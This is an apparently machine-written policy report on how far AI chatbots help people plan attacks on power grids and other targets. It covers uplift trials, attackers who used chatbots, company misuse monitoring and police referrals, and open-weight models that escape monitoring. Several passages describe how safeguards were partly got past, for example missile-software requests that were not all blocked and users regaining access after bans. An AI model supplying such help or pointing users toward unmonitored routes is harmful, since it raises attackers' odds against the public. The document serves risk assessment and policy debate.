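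The gap between having a good plan and carrying it out is probably smaller for a physical attack on a substation than for laboratory biology. The laboratory tasks were so difficult that about 19 in 20 novices failed, and better explanations could not give them the hands-on skill they lacked. Some attacks on the grid have needed less skill, judging by the "careless and sloppy" suspects who cut power in Washington state. When an attack is fairly easy to carry out, a better plan is more likely to lead to an outage. But the attacker is also more likely to succeed without AI, so AI has less room to improve the odds.

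The Baltimore and Nashville plots ended at stages that none of these trials tested. Participants did not have to find suppliers, recruit anyone or hide from the police. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and the materials. Gupta and colleagues asked experts to estimate whether the police would stop each plot, but an estimate based on a written plan does not test how a plotter would deal with an informant.

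For hacking, the gap between planning and doing may disappear, because an AI agent can carry out the steps as well as describe them.

### How quickly the results go out of date

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents available in April 2026 the challenges from an earlier cybersecurity trial with human participants. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. The human participants had eight hours and models from August 2025 or earlier. RAND published the new result four weeks after the trial's results.

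The second test had no comparison group, but this matters little for the harder challenges, because almost nobody had completed them in the trial. Like AISI's ranges, the challenges had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders, since AI may be helping them too.

Biology results will also become outdated. The models in the trials by Zhang and Hong were well over a year old by December 2026, and people have had more practice with AI since the trials. Trials measure how well users do with AI today, but decisions about releasing a model depend on how well users will do after several more years of experience. One of the experts that Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people confuse the two.

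*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that someone with a good plan still faces practical constraints, because they have to acquire materials, build what the plan requires and use it undetected. The paper adds that these barriers could weaken as AI systems gain access to purchasing platforms, robots and networked equipment.

Both arguments can be right, but for different attacks. A negative result from a 2025 hacking trial is no longer reassuring. For physical attacks, older trials probably understate today's uplift in planning, but there is less reason to think they understate uplift at the later stages.

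### What a trial on infrastructure could look like

A trial could use harmless tasks that require general skills similar to those needed for an attack, because asking volunteers to attack a substation would be unethical and a large collection of realistic attack plans would itself be dangerous. For example, volunteers could plan how to restore electricity to an invented town on a simulated grid that matches no real one. They would have to find scattered information, put steps in the right order and notice mistakes, without producing anything useful to an attacker.

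Romero-Severson and colleagues list five properties of a good task. First, it should be safe. It should also be hard enough that few people manage it without AI, and it should resemble what the trial is meant to represent. It should have separate stages, so that participants who fail one can still attempt the next. Finally, scoring should depend as little as possible on opinion. For example, the simulator in an infrastructure trial could record how many simulated households had power again after a fixed time.

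Making a trial safe also makes it less realistic. A harmless task won't trigger a chatbot's refusals, so the trial would measure how much the chatbot helps someone whom safeguards don't stop. Participants also wouldn't fear arrest or have the motivation of a committed extremist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that incentives can greatly affect performance, so the organisers would at least need to pay participants for good results and not just for attendance.

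A trial would be better with three groups than two: one with search engines only, one with search engines and AI, and one with search engines and a well-written human guide to the task. If the group with the guide did as well as the group with AI, that would support the sceptics' view that AI adds little for people who already have good written advice. The organisers could also test GAO's claim about hours instead of weeks or months by giving each group both a one-day deadline and a four-week one.

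Gupta and colleagues' definition of material uplift is a useful start because they set it in advance. But with a threshold of 10% of the scale, very different changes count equally. Raising the share of plans that are workable from 80% to 90% multiplies the planning factor in the risk formula by only 1.125, while raising it from 5% to 15% triples the factor.

A ratio would fit the formula better. The organisers could call uplift material if the whole 95% interval lay above 1.25, because expected harm would then rise by at least a quarter if nothing else changed. They could call any uplift in planning small if the whole interval lay below 1.25. If the interval included 1.25, the result would be inconclusive. If the true rates were 40% without AI and 60% with it, a trial would need roughly 500 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing material uplift. Such a trial would be larger than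 any described here and would still measure only the planning stage.

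## Attackers who consulted chatbots, and what the companies saw

Trials with volunteers cannot show whether real attackers turn to AI, but criminal investigations sometimes can, because chat services keep records and police search phones. Since January 2025, authorities have said that chatbots played some part in the preparations for at least four attacks in the United States and Canada. None of these attacks was on a power grid or water utility, and there is no publicly known case of someone consulting a chatbot and then physically attacking either.

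### Four attacks on people

On 1 January 2025 a vehicle exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas and injured seven people. The driver, US Army special forces soldier Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself moments earlier. Police said he had used ChatGPT while preparing, and the sheriff knew of no earlier case like it in the country. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him warnings along with information already public on the internet. Police did not establish that he needed ChatGPT's answers to carry out the attack, and as a trained soldier he probably needed less help than most people would.

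In May 2025 Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He died and four other people were hurt. Federal investigators said records from an AI chat application showed him looking for information about explosives. They also charged Daniel Park with supplying Bartkus with materials. If the charge is true, Bartkus had a human accomplice to provide what a chatbot could not. Skyler Philippi, in Nashville, thought he had one too. Park died in custody before trial, so no court tested the allegations.

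The other two attacks were shootings, and authorities say the gunmen used AI to plan them, according to ABC News. One killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI a year later, and the company said ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources. The second shooting, in February 2026, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Families of victims have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Too little is public about what the chatbot told the Tumbler Ridge attacker to judge whether the same help was available elsewhere, though people carried out similar shootings long before chatbots existed.

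Like the sceptics' reply to GAO's test, OpenAI's defence in the Las Vegas and Florida cases leaves out the work of putting public facts together. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time any of these attackers saved.

A chat log does not by itself show that a chatbot contributed to an attack, because chatbots are now so common that some attackers will have used one whether or not it helped. If 40% of people of an attacker's age used chatbots regularly, about 40% of attackers would have chat histories even if AI had no effect on violence. Some of those histories would include questions about the attack, just as search histories did before chatbots. The four cases do show that some people with violent plans will discuss their plans with a commercial chatbot, even though the company may be monitoring the conversation.

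### Missiles, drones and hackers

AI companies see attempts that never reach a court. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the failed attempt with the best public documentation, in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write missile guidance software. The Houthis, a rebel movement backed by Iran, control the area, according to SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026).

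The group used Claude in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but not all. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. It banned the group's accounts and passed on what it knew, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

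The people in Anthropic's cases of weapons development were not low-resource attackers. Anthropic says they already had the relevant expertise and hardware. Their failure lends some support to the view that building and testing hold people back more than design does. The support is limited because early rocket tests often fail even in well-funded programmes, and a missile is far harder to get right than anything the known attackers of substations have needed.

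Another case in the same report bears more directly on what small groups can do with autonomous drones. From mid-May 2026, a team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of armed drones that could choose targets without a human. The team got as far as simulations and tests on real circuit boards. Anthropic believes they were freelancers and not part of the Russian state, although they had ties to a university and claimed government funding that Anthropic could not verify. Their progress suggests that small teams of specialists, well above amateurs but well short of an army, are becoming able to write drone autonomy software themselves.

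Anthropic makes its strongest claims about hacking. It found that a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy had each sustained campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have taken a team of skilled people. It concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. The German sabotage investigation suggested the same about physical attacks.

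One victim was an energy company. The hackers claimed they could remotely control how fast electric cars charged in customers' homes. If that was true, they had reached equipment that draws power from the grid, but not the grid's own controls. They belonged to a criminal network that steals data and demands money for it, so they had little reason to cut anyone's power.

Anthropic picked these cases because they were unusual, and it can describe only the people it caught. In a separate analysis, it reported banning 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking, after automated systems or its own investigators found them. Nobody can tell whether these are most of the offending accounts or a small fraction, because the number that went unnoticed is unknown.

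### What the companies forbid and how they watch for it

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bars customers from using Claude to help destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water treatment plants. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) is more general, saying that the company may prohibit use for terrorism, weapons development and "destruction of property or systems". Using either company's chatbot to help attack a substation would clearly break its rules. The rules did not stop GAO's investigators from getting plans for such an attack, so a good deal depends on what the companies do when a chatbot fails to refuse.

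In the process OpenAI describes, automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave, and flag possible violations. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, including earlier activity on the account. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a fuller investigation. Banned users can appeal. If the investigation finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Its criteria can be met even if the user never states a target, a method or a time.

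That threshold fits a planned shooting better than a planned blackout. Someone who wants to cut a town's power at night without hurting anyone has broken OpenAI's rules and should lose the account. It is less clear whether the company would also call the police, because its post does not discuss attacks on utilities. It would have good reason to, since a blackout can kill people even if the plotter doesn't intend it, as the one in Moore County did.

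Monitoring makes it harder to prepare an attack unnoticed only if someone acts before the attack happens. In Las Vegas and Palm Springs, the chat records came to light after both attackers were dead, so they could help investigators understand the attacks but not prevent them. Such records may still deter others, help convict an accomplice, or help police who already suspect someone and ask the company for that person's conversations. Informants played a similar role in Baltimore and Nashville, but an informant can keep listening for months, while banning a user ends the conversation.

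A ban on its own is a weak measure. The person loses one source of help but remains free, and learns that somebody has noticed them. Anthropic reports that the operator of a platform used by biologists in countries where it does not offer Claude regained access within days of being banned in May 2026. Anthropic does not accuse the biologists of intending harm, but a determined plotter could presumably come back too.

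### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, which it said were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say which countries the cases came from, how many concerned a specific victim or how many led to an arrest. OpenAI also did not say whether any of the cases involved infrastructure.

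The company's other published figures give some sense of scale. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page covers the first half of 2026.

| What OpenAI reported | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to law enforcement over possible violence | July–September 2026 | More than 200 |
| Government requests for the content of conversations | January–June 2026 | 146 |
| Government requests for other user data | January–June 2026 | 620 |
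| Emergency requests from governments | January–June 2026 | 28 |
| Reports of suspected child sexual exploitation | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |

Per quarter, OpenAI reported suspected child exploitation about 300 times as often as possible violence. American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material when they find it, and software can recognise known images automatically. Plans for violence are much harder to recognise, and the law is less clear, so the ratio doesn't show that child exploitation is 300 times as common. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) says that chatbot companies have no clear legal duty to report planned violence, a gap that Senator Hassan's proposals would close.

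The worst known failure to report an attacker preceded the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, over conversations about violence. It decided that they did not amount to an imminent and credible threat, and it did not tell the police. The attacker later opened a second account. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. The following week the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI employees had raised alarms about the company's failures to report violent users.

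No one can know whether a call to police would have prevented the shooting, since officers would still have had to judge the threat and find legal grounds to act. But the case seriously weakens the argument that monitoring can offset the help chatbots give. The company did not alert police even though its automated system had flagged the account and staff had reviewed it.

A lower threshold would catch more such people but also produce more false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack. Automated screening flags 90 of them, along with 10,000 other users (1 in 10,000). Reviewers then refer 90% of the flagged plotters to the police and clear 99% of the flagged innocent users. The police would receive the names of 81 plotters and 100 innocent people. If the reviewers grew more cautious after a tragedy and cleared only 95% of the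 innocent users, they would refer 500 innocent people instead of 100.

One of the two cases OpenAI cited in support of its referrals concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic tag and an order to keep away from his son. Rijo reports that his lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but one side of a conversation is poor evidence of intent, and OpenAI could easily send the whole exchange.

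The privacy objection also applies to users who are never reported. To find a few hundred cases, OpenAI's systems have to examine the messages of a vast number of users, some of whom write about their health, their marriages or their anger. American police generally need a warrant to read such material, but a company can search its own service without one. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access and work under confidentiality rules, but users have to take this largely on trust. People who expect to be reported may also stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot that could have steered them towards help.

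Better figures would help settle how much privacy the public is giving up and what it gets in return. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. GAO may provide an outside answer. Nextgov reports that Representative Pfluger also asked it to examine how federal agencies work with technology firms to detect extremists who use AI.

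OpenAI is also changing what ChatGPT will discuss. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the chatbot will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, even where the same detail is available elsewhere online. It will also be able to end a chat with someone who is fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. Limiting detail that is already public makes sense only if collecting public information is a form of help, which OpenAI had played down in its replies about Las Vegas and Florida. This limit applies to mass attacks, so it may not cover sabotage that isn't meant to kill anyone.

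### Models that nobody is watching

No company can watch for warning signs when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Police may still find the chats if they seize the computer, but they would first need another reason to suspect its owner.

Switching to an open-weight model therefore matters even if it is no better than the commercial one. Suppose monitoring leads to the arrest of one in three plotters who use commercial chatbots. If half of all plotters moved to open-weight models, monitoring would catch only one in six. The share who get past it would rise from four in six to five in six, so expected harm would rise by a quarter.

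Attackers who switch to open-weight models get a weaker model, but the gap has been shrinking. If the lag in planning is similar to the four to five months that AISI measured for short hacking tasks, open-weight models caught up with the chatbots in GAO's April test around the end of the summer. But the largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a home computer has, and many people use them through hosting companies, which can monitor their customers if they choose to. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by up to a year. That longer lag is probably more relevant to a low-resource attacker who wants complete privacy.

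Many attackers will not bother to evade monitoring. Those in Las Vegas and Palm Springs used ordinary chat services, and Anthropic notes that people who state their bad intentions openly tend to be less sophisticated. Monitoring is therefore likely to work best against impulsive and careless plotters, who are also the people who might start plotting attacks if planning becomes easier.

Hackers have already moved towards tools that no company controls. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about an open-source program that directs an AI model through the stages of a break-in. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) reports that various attackers had used it since August against organisations around the world, in sectors that included energy. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. Greig's *FBI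 flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, the program let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once.

The program works with whichever AI model the user connects, and that choice affects detection. If the user connects a commercial model, its developer can notice the misuse and cut off the account, as Anthropic did with the hackers in its report. If the model is open-weight and runs on the user's own machine, only the victim's defences remain. The program's developer denied responsibility for the crimes and eventually took the program down, but copies were still spreading in November, along with a commercial version.

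The FBI's remark about minimal expertise is the most direct official statement that AI has lowered the bar for hackers. But the remark describes what the program makes possible, and the alert covers states and experienced criminals as well as beginners, with no count for each group. On 5 December, the FBI warned again of AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that this second warning named neither victims nor suspects. Press accounts of the two alerts describe break-ins and data theft, and mention no loss of power or water.
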